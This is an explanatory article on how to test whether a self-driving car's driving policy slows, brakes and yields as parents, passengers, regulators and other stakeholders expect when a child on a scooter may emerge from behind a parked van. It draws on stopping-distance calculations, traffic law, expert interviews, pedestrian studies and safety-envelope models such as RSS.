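# Testing whether a self-driving car brakes and chooses its speed as people intend near a child

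## The situation, the stakeholders and the question being tested

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of a car's driving within specified conditions, with no human driver attending. Robotaxis, such as those run by Alphabet's Waymo, use these systems. The driving policy is the part of the system that turns what the car perceives into speed, braking and steering. The policy matters a great deal near children because the car has to choose its speed before anyone knows what a child will do. Engineers can check fairly easily whether a car hits someone in a test. An alignment test judges more broadly whether the policy behaves as a specified group of people want it to.

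In an example scene, a car drives at 30 km/h towards a marked crossing while a child on a kick scooter rolls along the pavement towards the same crossing. A parked van stands between them, so the car's sensors detect her only intermittently. Engineers call anything that hides a road user from the sensors an occlusion. The child may stop at the kerb, carry on along the pavement or roll straight into the road, and she may well not have decided yet.

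The car can keep its speed or slow by a few kilometres per hour, which a passenger would hardly notice. It can also brake early, so that it passes the van slowly enough to stop, or it can stop before the crossing and wait until the child has crossed or gone away.

Deciding how a self-driving car should drive near a child is less dramatic than the well-known cases in which the car must choose whom to kill. *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, an article in The Conversation, was written by a philosopher who expected to discuss such cases with engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research, but found that lab meetings were about how a car should approach a crosswalk. That question turned out to be hard because, the article argues, a car going faster than walking pace cannot rule out hitting a child who runs out at the last second, and walking pace is far too slow for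 people who need to get somewhere. A company settles this trade-off once for every car that runs its software, whereas human drivers settle it anew on each street.

Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, made such a choice explicit for a crosswalk where something blocks the car's view. They started from human values such as safety, legality and mobility, and modelled the car's approach as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker cannot see the full situation and acts on probabilities. Their policy sets the car's acceleration according to its current belief that a pedestrian is crossing. They ran it on an experimental vehicle on a closed course. Any such policy trades seconds of delay against risk to a pedestrian at some rate, whether or not anyone specified that rate deliberately.

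### Stopping distance, and slowing before there is anyone to see

The distance a car needs to stop, counted from the moment a hazard becomes visible, is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed, t the response time before the brakes act, and a the deceleration once they do. The first term is the ground the car covers before braking and the second is the braking itself. Take a response time of 1.5 s and braking of 7 m/s². From 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) the car travels 12.5 m before it starts to brake and another 5 m while braking, about 17.5 m in all. From 20 km/h the total is about 10.5 m.

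If the scooter comes out from behind the van 12 m ahead, the car stops with 1.5 m to spare at 20 km/h, but at 30 km/h it reaches the child's path before its brakes begin to act.

The 1.5 s delay and the braking rate are both illustrative. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) also uses 1.5 s, as a typical human delay. The braking rate is fairly gentle. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) cites an average stopping distance of 132 feet from 60 mph for passenger vehicles, which implies a deceleration of about 8.9 m/s². A wet road would reduce the braking a car can achieve.

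The response time matters more than the braking figure here, and people who accept the same stopping-distance formula could still disagree about how to use a quicker response. An automated system that responds in half a second can pass the van at about 33 km/h and still stop in the same 10.5 m that a driver with a typical human response time needs from 20 km/h. A developer could reasonably say that the faster car is just as safe. A parent could reply that the quicker response should give the child more margin rather than let the passenger go faster, and that if the child appears within those 10.5 m, the faster car will hit her harder.

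Two kinds of slowing need separate names. Precautionary slowing means reducing speed because someone might enter the road, before anyone has. Reactive braking means braking after the car has detected a person entering its path. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a rule-based example driver that slows on the approach to the hidden area and holds the lower speed, then begins a separate braking response only after a pedestrian emerges. The example driver approaches each scenario and its paired control in the same way up to the moment of emergence, because a car that cannot see behind the van cannot slow only when a child is there. Precautionary slowing therefore adds a little time at every van, though on most days no one benefits from it.

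### Who wants what

In August 2026 a two-year-old fell while crossing a street in San Francisco with her father. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign had begun to move into the intersection as she stumbled. The father pushed her stroller between the car and the child, and the car stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. He believes she could easily have died. Waymo says that its sensors had detected the pedestrians, that the car had already stopped before he stepped in, and that it operated safely. The car hit no one, but the two sides still disagree about whether it drove acceptably. Even if Waymo is right about the order of events, it is still open to question whether the car should have set off at all.

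A stakeholder is anyone, inside or outside the car, with a legitimate claim on how the car behaves in a scene. The scooter scene has at least six. The entries below are reasoned guesses at what each stakeholder would think of the four options, and a survey could show that some are wrong.

| Stakeholder | Keep speed | Ease off | Brake early | Stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Danger if she rolls out | Some margin, and a cue that the car may yield | Room for the car to stop | Time to cross, if she wants to cross |
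| Parent | Unacceptable | Probably too little beside a van | About right | Welcome |
| Passenger | Quickest, unless it ends in an emergency stop | Hardly noticeable | A few seconds lost | Irritating if the child never crosses |
| Following driver | No disturbance, with the same exception | Easy to follow | Fine if gradual | Delay, and a risk of running into the car if it stops suddenly |
| Regulator | Hard to defend | Depends on the margin left | Easy to justify | Tolerable once, a problem at every crossing |
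| Developer | Fast trips and a very bad day in court | Cheap | Defensible | Safe-looking, but customers may drift away |

Most of the stakeholders could accept early, gentle braking, but they disagree about how early the car should brake, how slowly it should drive, and how long it should wait for a child who shows no sign of crossing.

The child has the most at stake and is the least able to speak for herself. She is a vulnerable road user, a person on the road without a vehicle's protection, and she needs to stay out of the car's way and be able to tell what it is about to do. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) looked at 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated in front of turning vehicles, nine of them automated. In several cases the pedestrian slowed down although the automated car had made no sudden movement, and the suggested explanation is that the car had not visibly slowed. This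 explanation is tentative and there were only nine automated cases, but it gives the child a second reason to want the car to slow early, because seeing it slow would help her tell what it is about to do.

Stopping for her can also put her at risk, because a stopped vehicle can hide the next one. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026), a virtual reality study, concludes that checking whether a vehicle slows or yields may not be enough, since the vehicle may also block the pedestrian's view of further dangers. A robotaxi hides much less than a truck, so the problem is presumably smaller here, but it would remain on a road with two lanes in each direction.

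Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. One wanted the car to act early even when it is uncertain whether a pedestrian or cyclist is there, and to keep an extra buffer when something blocks the view. Another wanted passengers spared harsh braking and needless yielding. A third warned that unnecessary stops disrupt traffic and frustrate other drivers, and a fourth observed that a car which puts zero risk first might not move at all. These experts were speaking on behalf of passengers and pedestrians, which is weaker evidence than hearing from those people directly. The first two wishes are mostly compatible, because a car that slows early for the van rarely needs to brake hard for the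 child. They conflict when the car stops for a child who is only passing by.

A car that brakes whenever it is in doubt can put the driver behind it at risk. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that automated cars distribute risk between road users in ordinary traffic, explicitly or implicitly, and that "hitting the brakes" does not evade the moral question. In a Denver case that Maxwell mentions, an unoccupied Waymo car stopped suddenly in the street and set off a chain-reaction crash involving three human-driven vehicles. Police found the robotaxi not at fault and cited one of the human drivers for following too closely. That settles blame under traffic law, but the people in those vehicles may still have had a reasonable claim to a gentler stop.

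Regulators want a standard they can apply to every company, in addition to any duties towards children already in traffic law. According to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International, a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems would require evidence that a system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. The regulation is not in force. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the text will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. The phrase "competent human driver" does not specify how much such a driver would slow for a scooter behind a van. To answer that, testers use a benchmark called a reference driver, which is a model of how a competent, attentive human would respond.

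*Self-driving but guided by people* points out that a manufacturer may determine how a car decides in uncertain situations, or may leave this to emerge from the system, at the risk that the car won't behave as society expects. For example, a policy trained on human driving could learn a habit of driving near parked vans that no one at the company chose.

### Missing the child and driving as intended

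A test that only counts collisions would pass two cars that don't drive as people intend. The first car keeps its 30 km/h past the van, and the child happens to stop at the kerb. The log shows no collision or hard braking, but given the arithmetic above, that was luck. The second car stops abruptly for every person within ten metres of any kerb. It won't hit the child, but it will frustrate its passengers and everyone behind it.

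The same real-world software can show both faults. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe completed 150 crosswalk runs without a collision. However, in 27% of the runs it braked less than a minimal safety margin required, and in 99 runs it left five seconds or more between the pedestrian's passage and its own.

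Conversely, a car can drive well and still hit someone. If it passes the van at 20 km/h and the scooter shoots out three metres ahead, the car will hit the child. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues allow for this. They define good driving by what road users believe drivers ought to do, within what is physically and technically feasible, rather than by what people have learned to expect. Many drivers speed, for example, and a child may well expect it, but nobody wants a car to copy them. Under this definition, a severe collision can count as a reasonable risk if the driving was proper. That seems right in principle, since otherwise only a stationary car would pass. But four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, which has an interest in a definition of proper driving that its cars can meet even when they crash. Waymo said its system had reduced the harm when one of its cars struck a child in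 Santa Monica in January 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

The paper's oldest example resembles the scooter scene. In New York in 1899, Henry Bliss stepped down from a streetcar, and a car hit and killed him. The car was driving unusually close to the streetcar because of a parked truck. The driver was charged with manslaughter and acquitted. The city had no traffic code yet, so he had broken no traffic law. The paper argues that he should still have foreseen passengers stepping out and slowed before he entered the gap.

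A court can ask a human driver what he was thinking, but testers of a driving policy mostly see the braking. A car that slows before the van may be allowing for a hidden child, mistaking a shadow for an obstacle, or preparing to turn just after the crossing. All three would look the same on a speed trace, but only the first would reliably protect a child on another street. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana proposes that many critical judgements about people rest on behaviour alone and overlook the reasons that shape it, and the same point applies to driving policies.

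The evidence begins with law, surveys and interviews with experts, because they supply the expectations a test has to start from. Theory comes next, covering how to turn an expectation into something measurable and how much observed driving can prove about a car's priorities. The third kind of evidence is tests of scenarios in simulation and on tracks. A scenario is a described traffic situation with parameters, such as the scooter's speed, and fixing every parameter gives one test case. Experiments on why the car braked follow, then logs from ordinary driving, and finally investigated incidents. Analysts of these incidents often use a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened had one thing been different, such as the driver or the approach speed.

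## What the law, the public and experts expect of a car near a child

### Legal duties towards a child who may step out

German and Austrian law come close to describing the scooter scene. Since 1980, section 3(2a) of Germany's road traffic regulations has required drivers to make sure that they do not endanger children, older people or people who need help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. Kockelke and Ahrens (1982) set out the official reasoning in *Fahrverhalten von Kraftfahrern bei der Begegnung mit Kindern nach der StVO-Änderung*, a study for the Federal Highway Research Institute. The government wanted drivers to take the utmost care, so slowing down and being ready to brake are not enough on their own. The duty covers only people whom the driver sees, would see with proper care, or has reason to expect. A child hidden by a van near a school would plausibly count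 as someone to expect.

The regulation gives no speed. According to announcements at the time, 50 km/h is too fast beside full parking bays in a residential area, but Kockelke and Ahrens point out that the duty could sometimes require a speed close to 0 km/h. Specialists doubted from the start that a driver could always rule out danger.

Austrian road users may normally trust each other to follow the rules, but the law makes an exception for children. Drivers must slow down and be ready to brake for them, according to the text on JUSLINE, an online collection of Austrian law. According to a summary of Supreme Court rulings on the same site, a driver who notices children at the roadside must slow down enough to prevent a crash if they try to cross. In 1975 the court considered 50 km/h too fast for approaching a group of children by the road.

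The stopping-distance formula can convert the court's wording into a maximum speed. Suppose the child steps out 5 m ahead and the car brakes at 7 m/s². To stop in time, a driver who takes 1.5 s to respond could be going no faster than about 10 km/h, and an automated system that takes 0.5 s no faster than about 20 km/h. If the child steps out 1 m ahead, hardly any speed is low enough. The law doesn't specify which distance to assume, so a tester has to choose one in advance, whereas a court can decide after a crash what the driver should have allowed for.

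Britain's Highway Code marks legal requirements with "must" and advice with "should". A driver must give way to someone already on a zebra crossing and should give way to someone waiting at one. The code also advises drivers to go slowly past parked vehicles, and warns that children may misjudge a vehicle's speed and step out. The rules that apply to a child still rolling along the pavement are therefore mostly advice. Ignoring the advice is not an offence in itself, but a court can take it into account.

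California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian in a crosswalk and to slow down as needed for her safety. It also forbids pedestrians to leave the kerb suddenly when a vehicle is close enough to be an immediate hazard. Until the child enters the crosswalk, the car is mainly subject to a general duty to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions. A car that passes the van at 30 km/h could therefore breach the German rule without breaking any specific crosswalk duty in California.

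Manufacturers of automated vehicles in California must certify that their systems are designed to comply with the Vehicle Code. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote an exception in the state's regulations for when departing from the code is necessary to make occupants or other road users safer. So even a tester checking only legal compliance would sometimes have to judge which action was safer.

### The careful and competent driver

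The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Under the Act, a vehicle drives "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025, when it was planning to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The period for objecting to the United Nations regulation runs until the end of January 2027.

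A "careful and competent" driver is clearly meant to be better than average, but models of such a driver can differ widely. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe two that appear in an older UN regulation on automated lane keeping. The Careful and Competent Driver Model comes from Japan's carmakers. The Fuzzy Safety Model represents a driver who anticipates a collision and brakes in proportion to the risk. When other researchers compared both models with recordings of real drivers, the Japanese model generally responded to hazards later than people did, and the Fuzzy Safety Model responded earlier.

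Neither model helps much with the scooter. Suryana and colleagues note that the UN's benchmarks deal with events such as another vehicle cutting in or braking ahead. They call these cases ethically straightforward because everyone involved gains from avoiding the crash. Slowing down as a precaution is different because it delays the passenger to protect a child who may never cross.

International standards also set out principles for ordinary driving. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite ISO 39003, a standard on the ethics of automated driving. Its rules include always being prepared for other vehicles to appear suddenly and showing respect and kindness to other road users. The researchers find such principles laudable but of little practical use. The principles probably wouldn't help an engineer choose between 20 and 25 km/h.

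### What drivers did after the law changed

Kockelke and Ahrens also checked whether German drivers followed the new rule. In May and June 1981, 40 students in Cologne each drove an instrumented car around a 50 km route without knowing what the researchers were measuring. Part of the route ran through a housing estate with schools and kindergartens. The researchers analysed 288 encounters, mostly with children, and in nearly all of them the person was on the road or within about 2 m of it.

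On their first drive through the estate, the students had 115 of these encounters and touched the brake in one. On straight stretches they passed people at an average of 47.5 km/h, only 1 km/h below their overall average for those stretches. They had a foot on the accelerator in 76% of the encounters with a lone child.

The students then answered questions in the parked car. More than 70% said they had noticed children, and three-quarters of that group said the children had affected their driving. Most meant they had paid more attention, and only about a quarter said they had also slowed down. Over 90% of those who had heard of the rule said they had not changed how they drove. Many explained that they had always looked out for children.

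After explaining the rule in detail, the researchers told the students that the test was over and secretly recorded the drive back through the estate. The average passing speed on the straights fell to 41.5 km/h, mainly because the students drove more slowly along the whole street. They slowed for each child hardly more than before, and touched the brake in 6 of 115 encounters.

The lower speed would still have made a large difference in a crash. Kockelke and Ahrens calculated how fast the car would hit a child who ran out 20 m ahead if the driver took one second to respond. The impact speed would be about 32 km/h at the first drive's average speed and about 14 km/h at the second's.

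A test that only checks for a dip in speed as the car nears each child would give the second drive little credit, although driving slowly along the whole street also protects children whom the driver can't see. Kockelke and Ahrens prefer a lower speed throughout residential areas for this reason. They also worry that a child could take hard braking as an invitation to cross, and that drivers behind the car might not see the same need to slow down.

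The study is limited because its drivers were young and mostly men, the researchers recorded the second drive straight after explaining the rule, and driving in Cologne may well have improved since 1981. Even so, the gap between what the students said and what they did is a good reason not to rely on surveys alone. Basing a reference driver on observed driving is also risky, because one fitted to the first drives would drive past a child at nearly 50 km/h with the accelerator pressed.

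### Drivership: what drivers ought to do

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues propose a definition of good driving, which they call "drivership", that offers a way to describe the gap in Cologne. The three authors who don't work at Waymo are at Santa Clara University, West Virginia University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

The paper calls beliefs about what drivers will do empirical expectations, and beliefs about what they ought to do normative expectations. It adds "furtherance" expectations, which concern what drivers could do to improve traffic for everyone, beyond what people now regard as an obligation. A parent in Cologne might have expected cars to pass at 47 km/h while believing they ought to pass at 30. If automated cars began to pass at 20 because they have no driver to get impatient, the slower speed could start as a furtherance expectation and later become a normal demand.

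Drivership rests on normative expectations. It covers both safety and courtesy, but safety comes first. A driver can meet the standard while being discourteous, but not while being unsafe. A car that kept up its speed past the van to please the driver behind would therefore fail if it put the child at risk.

Normative expectations seem a better starting point for an alignment test than either the law or average driving, but they are hard to find out. The paper lists research, traffic rules, training materials for new drivers, structured interviews and casual conversations as possible sources, but doesn't rank them. It leaves differences between places for future discussion, and treats it as an open question whether people expect more of automated cars than of human drivers. Sometimes society has no settled expectation, and the paper gives the example of talking on a hands-free phone while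 driving. How slowly a car should pass a parked van might well be another example.

Another difficulty is that a footnote limits drivership to norms that most of the target population follow. Taken literally, this would have excluded the German duty to slow down near children in 1981, since few of the drivers in Cologne followed it. This is presumably unintended, since the paper doesn't excuse speeding on the ground that it is common. But a developer who wanted an easy standard could use the footnote to justify one.

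The paper also draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who looks for principles that no one could reasonably reject. His test may rule out passing the van at 30 km/h if the parents of young children reasonably reject that speed, even if 95% of road users would accept it and a majority test would favour it over a slower one.

The authors partly answer this by pointing out that most people change roles. Someone who drives to work is a pedestrian after parking, so people who set expectations for drivers also live with them on foot. This is a fair point about adults, but children, who walk, ride scooters and sit in the back seat, never drive and don't take part in setting the rules.

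### What the Delft experts said

Suryana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology invited 35 specialists and interviewed 18 of them. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology. The team did not survey the public.

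The researchers sorted the answers to their opening questions, which were about manoeuvres in general, into thirteen categories of reasons. Five of these largely concern what the car owes other people:

- regulatory compliance
- risk minimisation
- fairness
- social legitimacy, which means driving in a way that others see as fair and courteous
- adaptation to local norms

Efficiency, comfort and public acceptance matter especially to passengers and to companies that want to keep their customers. The other categories are environmental responsibility, interaction with people on the road, continuous monitoring of the surroundings, handing control to a human, and that human's readiness to take it. The last two hardly apply to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

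The categories don't determine how fast a car should drive near a child. One expert wanted cars to limit their speed in pedestrian zones. Another thought a car should depart from the posted limit to match surrounding traffic when keeping strictly to the limit would increase the risk. On the main road through the Cologne estate, about 40% of the students drove faster than 50 km/h on the straight stretches. A car that matched their speed would have been much more dangerous to a child, even though it fitted in with the traffic.

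The experts then watched a short video in which an automated car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting to get to. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty. The researchers asked what the people in the scene would do next and why.

Most answers were therefore predictions, and several experts predicted that a human would take over and pass the cyclist. Some also volunteered what the car *should* do. The paper identifies six who argued for overtaking despite the markings and one, the only legal specialist in the group, who argued for staying behind. This does not show that most of the 18 experts wanted the car to break the rule. The count of six is also a little uncertain, because the paper elsewhere describes one of them as a supporter of strict rule-following.

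Experts who favoured overtaking thought that staying behind could hold up traffic, make the cyclist uncomfortable and create new risks. Those who opposed it also gave safety as their main reason. The experts disagreed about what the law required, too, as one British expert thought it was legal to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety should always come first and that cars should follow the rules by default, with limited departures where a rule conflicts with other important aims and safety is fully maintained.

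If a tester treated the law as a complete statement of what people want, a car that overtook the cyclist would fail, even though six experts thought it should overtake. The experts were willing for the car to cross the line partly because the other lane was empty. A car that bends the rules near a child will usually make her less safe to save someone else time, so a tester would need further argument to apply the same leniency to the scooter scene.

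The more likely error near a child is that a car complies with every specific rule but still goes faster than the child's parents would accept. Testers should therefore report compliance with the rules separately from agreement with stakeholders' wishes, and state which jurisdiction's rules they used.

### How people on foot read a slowing car

The experts spoke about pedestrians in general terms, but a person at the kerb first needs to know whether a particular car will stop. In *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds funded by Nissan, Tzigieras (2025) asked 30 adults in an immersive simulator to make that judgement. The car had no visible driver, and the experiment used 18 combinations of starting speed, time to arrival and driving manoeuvre.

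The participants didn't go by deceleration alone. Their beliefs also depended on the car's speed, how soon it would reach them and what it had done earlier in the approach. The thesis builds on research that describes such judgements with Bayes' rule, which for this case can be written as

P(stopping | motion, setting) ∝ P(motion | stopping, setting) × P(stopping | setting)

The left side is how strongly the pedestrian believes the car is stopping. The first term on the right is how well the car's motion so far fits that of a stopping car, and the second is how likely the pedestrian thought stopping was before watching the car move.

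Tzigieras's first model relied on visual cues of braking, and it did poorly when the car held a constant speed. His second model assumed that pedestrians expect a driver to take whatever action is most beneficial, and it did poorly when the car had almost stopped. A combined model matched the participants' average beliefs almost perfectly, both in the first experiment and in a second one that included new speeds and manoeuvres. This suggests that people combine what they see with what they expect, although a close fit to averages doesn't prove that they reason this way.

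A tester therefore cannot use a fixed deceleration threshold to tell whether someone feels that a car is yielding. Two cars can brake equally hard while one is travelling faster or started braking later, and a person at the kerb may trust only one of them to stop.

Watching whether people cross is not a reliable substitute for asking them whether they think the car is stopping. Tzigieras discusses Tian and colleagues' earlier analysis of his first experiment. When the car was far away, people crossed more in the situations where they were less inclined to think it was stopping, which suggests that they were relying on the gap to the car. When the car was close and yielding, crossing was associated with believing that it was stopping. A pedestrian who crosses early may have seen enough room, so her crossing is not evidence that the car signalled its intention well.

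### Children as participants

Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2024), in *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, reviewed 31 experiments published between 2010 and 2020, four of which examined vehicle speed. In some of these four, people were less willing to cross in front of slower vehicles when the time gap was the same, probably because a faster car is further away and so seems to leave more room. A three-second gap is 25 m at 30 km/h and about 42 m at 50 km/h.

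One of the four experiments compared adults with children. The adults behaved normally, but the children crossed hastily and took risks when the automated car was fast and the gap was narrow. Tran and colleagues report this result in a single sentence, so it can't support much by itself. If it holds up, the car's approach speed affects both how long it takes to stop and how sensibly a child behaves in front of it.

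Seven of the reviewed experiments varied how the car drove, and the results indicated that slowing early could show people what the car was going to do. An expert in the Delft interviews also said that slowing down can signal to pedestrians that the car is yielding or inviting them to cross. This helps a child who wants to cross in front of the car, but it could be dangerous if the car slows slightly for the van and she takes that as an invitation when the car isn't going to stop.

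In five of the experiments the car slowed down every time. One research team warned that participants might come to expect this and step straight into the road. A child who learned from robotaxis that cars always stop could do the same on a real street, in front of a human driver like the ones in Cologne.

Virtual reality lets researchers study such situations without putting anyone in danger, but people behave differently in it. The review reports that participants were more inclined to take risks when they couldn't get hurt, and that they overestimated vehicle speeds. In 29 of the 31 experiments, participants dealt with only one vehicle at a time, while a street outside a school usually has more.

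None of these studies asked children how they wanted the car to drive. Kockelke and Ahrens filmed children from the car, Tzigieras tested adults, and the Delft team interviewed specialists. Asking parents would help, but a parent may want every car to drive very slowly past the school, while a ten-year-old on a scooter may mostly want the car to get out of her way. For younger children, observing how they respond to a car approaching in different ways in a safe simulator is probably more useful than asking what speed they would like.

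Later in the interviews, the Delft team tried to include the perspectives of people who weren't present. It asked the experts to imagine being the passenger, the cyclist and a road policymaker in turn, and to rate from 0 to 100 how far the car considered each one's intentions at seven moments of an overtaking manoeuvre. The team left the analysis of these answers for future work. Most adults can probably imagine being a cyclist, since many of them cycle. It is much harder for them to imagine being a six-year-old who can't tell how fast a car is coming, and a tester who relied on their ratings would have little idea how wrong the ratings were.

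## Turning an expectation into a criterion that can be measured

Parents may want cars to take care near children, but a tester can't measure that without a criterion that turns a recording of the car's approach into a pass, a fail or a score. Engineers have proposed five main kinds of criteria, and the same car can pass under one and fail under another: safety envelopes, ranked or logical rules, satisfaction scores for each stakeholder, comparison with a reference driver, and human ratings.

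### A child who arrives in one second

Suppose the child rides out from behind the van at 3 m/s and first becomes visible when she is 3 m from the car's path. She reaches it 1.0 s later. The car takes 0.3 s to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², which leaves 0.7 s of braking before she arrives. If the car has to be stationary by then, the highest speed it can be doing is

v = a·(T − t) = 7 × (1.0 − 0.3) = 4.9 m/s

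where a is the deceleration, T the time the child needs to reach the car's path and t the car's response time. This is about 18 km/h.

A car that approaches at 30 km/h is still moving at about 12 km/h when the child reaches its path. It stops half a second later, after travelling 7.5 m since she came into view. Whether it hits her depends on how far away it was when she appeared.

The limit is very sensitive to these inputs. If the car takes 0.5 s to respond, the limit drops to about 13 km/h, and if it takes a full second, no speed is low enough. Moving the car one metre further from the van gives it another third of a second and raises the limit to 26 km/h.

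*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) describes keeping further away as the most important measure against hidden dangers, citing earlier work from the same group on its value. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues would probably find a response time of 0.3 s optimistic. They assume 1 s in their own calculations because, although a perception system may recognise a new road user in 0.4 s or less, the brakes also need time to act.

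### Safety envelopes

A safety envelope is the space a car must keep clear so that it can stop in time, given how other people might reasonably behave. The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed for the driving-technology company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

Under RSS, an engineer calculates a minimum safe distance for each pair of road users, assuming that each may accelerate during the response time and then brakes at a stated rate or harder. With a response time of 0.5 s and a rate of 2 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, a pedestrian standing on a residential street could move 50 cm before stopping, so the car must be able to stop more than 50 cm from her. If two road users come closer than the safe distance, each must make a "proper response", which usually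 means braking. Anyone who fails to do so is responsible if they collide.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove that no collisions can happen if everyone follows the RSS rules. This gives little assurance near a school, because the child would have to follow them too. The paper accepts that accidents will happen and aims for a car that never causes one. Graubohm and colleagues object that showing the car isn't responsible for an accident doesn't show that its risk is reasonable. The equations also can't determine where assertive driving becomes aggressive. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS as obligations and permissions, points out that this line is a social one.

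RSS has a separate rule for limited visibility. The car must allow for a road user in every hidden spot, moving at any speed, unless that would be unreasonable. The 2017 paper includes a child behind a parked car among its examples, but it lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not cut in front of it. The car at 30 km/h therefore satisfies the rule, provided it brakes properly once the child appears. The paper leaves open what speeds to assume for hidden road users and calls for regulators to help set the model's parameters. A regulator could insist on a stricter assumption near schools.

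Mobileye has also published a much stricter version. Its *AVs and the drive for pedestrian safety* covers pedestrians who emerge between parked cars under the fourth rule of RSS. Graubohm and colleagues quote the details from Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies RSS to crash types from the US road safety regulator. The car escapes responsibility for hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden area only if it stops accelerating as soon as she is visible and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than hers.

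In the scooter scene, the car approaching at 30 km/h averages 6.6 m/s in the second before the child reaches its path. It fails because this exceeds the child's speed of 3 m/s. The highest approach speed that passes is about 17 km/h. Yet the same document rejects worst-case assumptions about hidden pedestrians as "too defensive", because they would keep a car below 1 m/s even 5 m away from the parked vehicles. Graubohm and colleagues find Mobileye's explanations contradictory, and they seem right.

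Their own speed limit for passing parked vehicles is

v < √(t²a² + 2a·s) − t·a

where s is the distance to the point at which a hidden person could step in front of the car. The limit applies only while she could still get there before the front of the car does.

The hardest case is a car that would reach this point at the same moment as the child, so that s = v·T. With the scooter's numbers, such a car can stop short of her from any speed below 9.8 m/s (about 35 km/h). This is twice the highest speed from which it could stop by the time she arrives. The limit is higher because the car may still be moving when she enters its path, as long as it stops before reaching her.

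The car at 30 km/h passes this test, but if it is a little closer when the child appears, its front gets past her first and she may ride into its side. Graubohm and colleagues leave out side collisions because a pedestrian can run into the side of even a stationary car. But a car 4.5 m long takes about half a second to go by at 30 km/h, and few parents would call it a success if their child rode into its side.

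Much of the disagreement concerns what the car may assume about the child. Standard 2846, published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, defines a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. Developers can express these assumptions as bounds on quantities such as speed. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) raises the question of whether a driver would expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road suddenly, or would rely on experience of what is reasonably foreseeable.

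Experience is probably a good guide for an adult walking along the pavement, but a worse one for a child on a scooter. Graubohm and colleagues report that Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, uses a child dummy moving at 5 km/h, and that European Union rules for automated vehicles use the same speed for pedestrians. If a tester assumed 5 km/h instead of the scooter's 3 m/s (about 11 km/h), the highest speed from which the car could stop in time would rise from 18 to 47 km/h.

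A later recommended practice from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose and validate such values, but IEEE cautions that following the practice does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

Cautious assumptions make a drive take longer. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car passing three recreational vehicles on a 30 km/h street, with 0.325 m to spare. They assumed that a hidden person walks at 1.6 m/s and that the car takes 1 s to respond and brakes at 6.5 m/s². With these assumptions, the car's average speed while passing fell from 8.3 to 2.9 m/s, and the whole stretch took 29 s instead of 17 s. With extremely pessimistic assumptions, it took 76 s.

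Even the milder version braked uncomfortably, almost to a standstill, at each vehicle and still couldn't have avoided a child who ran out. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't decide alone which collisions a car may fail to avoid. Passing a test based on a safety envelope therefore means little unless the tester also publishes the envelope's assumptions.

### Ranked and logical rules

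Another approach is to write the expectation down as rules and check whether the car follows them. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, did this for Britain's Highway Code. They went through all 307 rules, left out those that don't concern automated cars, and split others into parts, which produced a program with 313 rules.

Each rule in the program links a situation to one or more actions, each labelled "must" or "should". The situation consists of a context (normal driving or an emergency), facts the car has registered about the road, and things it plans to do. If the car's description of the scene contains everything in a rule's situation, the program returns that rule's actions. For example, a car that registers seriously reduced visibility must switch on its headlights and should switch on its fog lights.

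While the child is still behind the van, the rules about giving way don't apply, and the advice on passing parked vehicles doesn't specify a speed. The car therefore breaks no "must" rule by driving at 30 km/h, though a tester could record that it may have ignored some advice.

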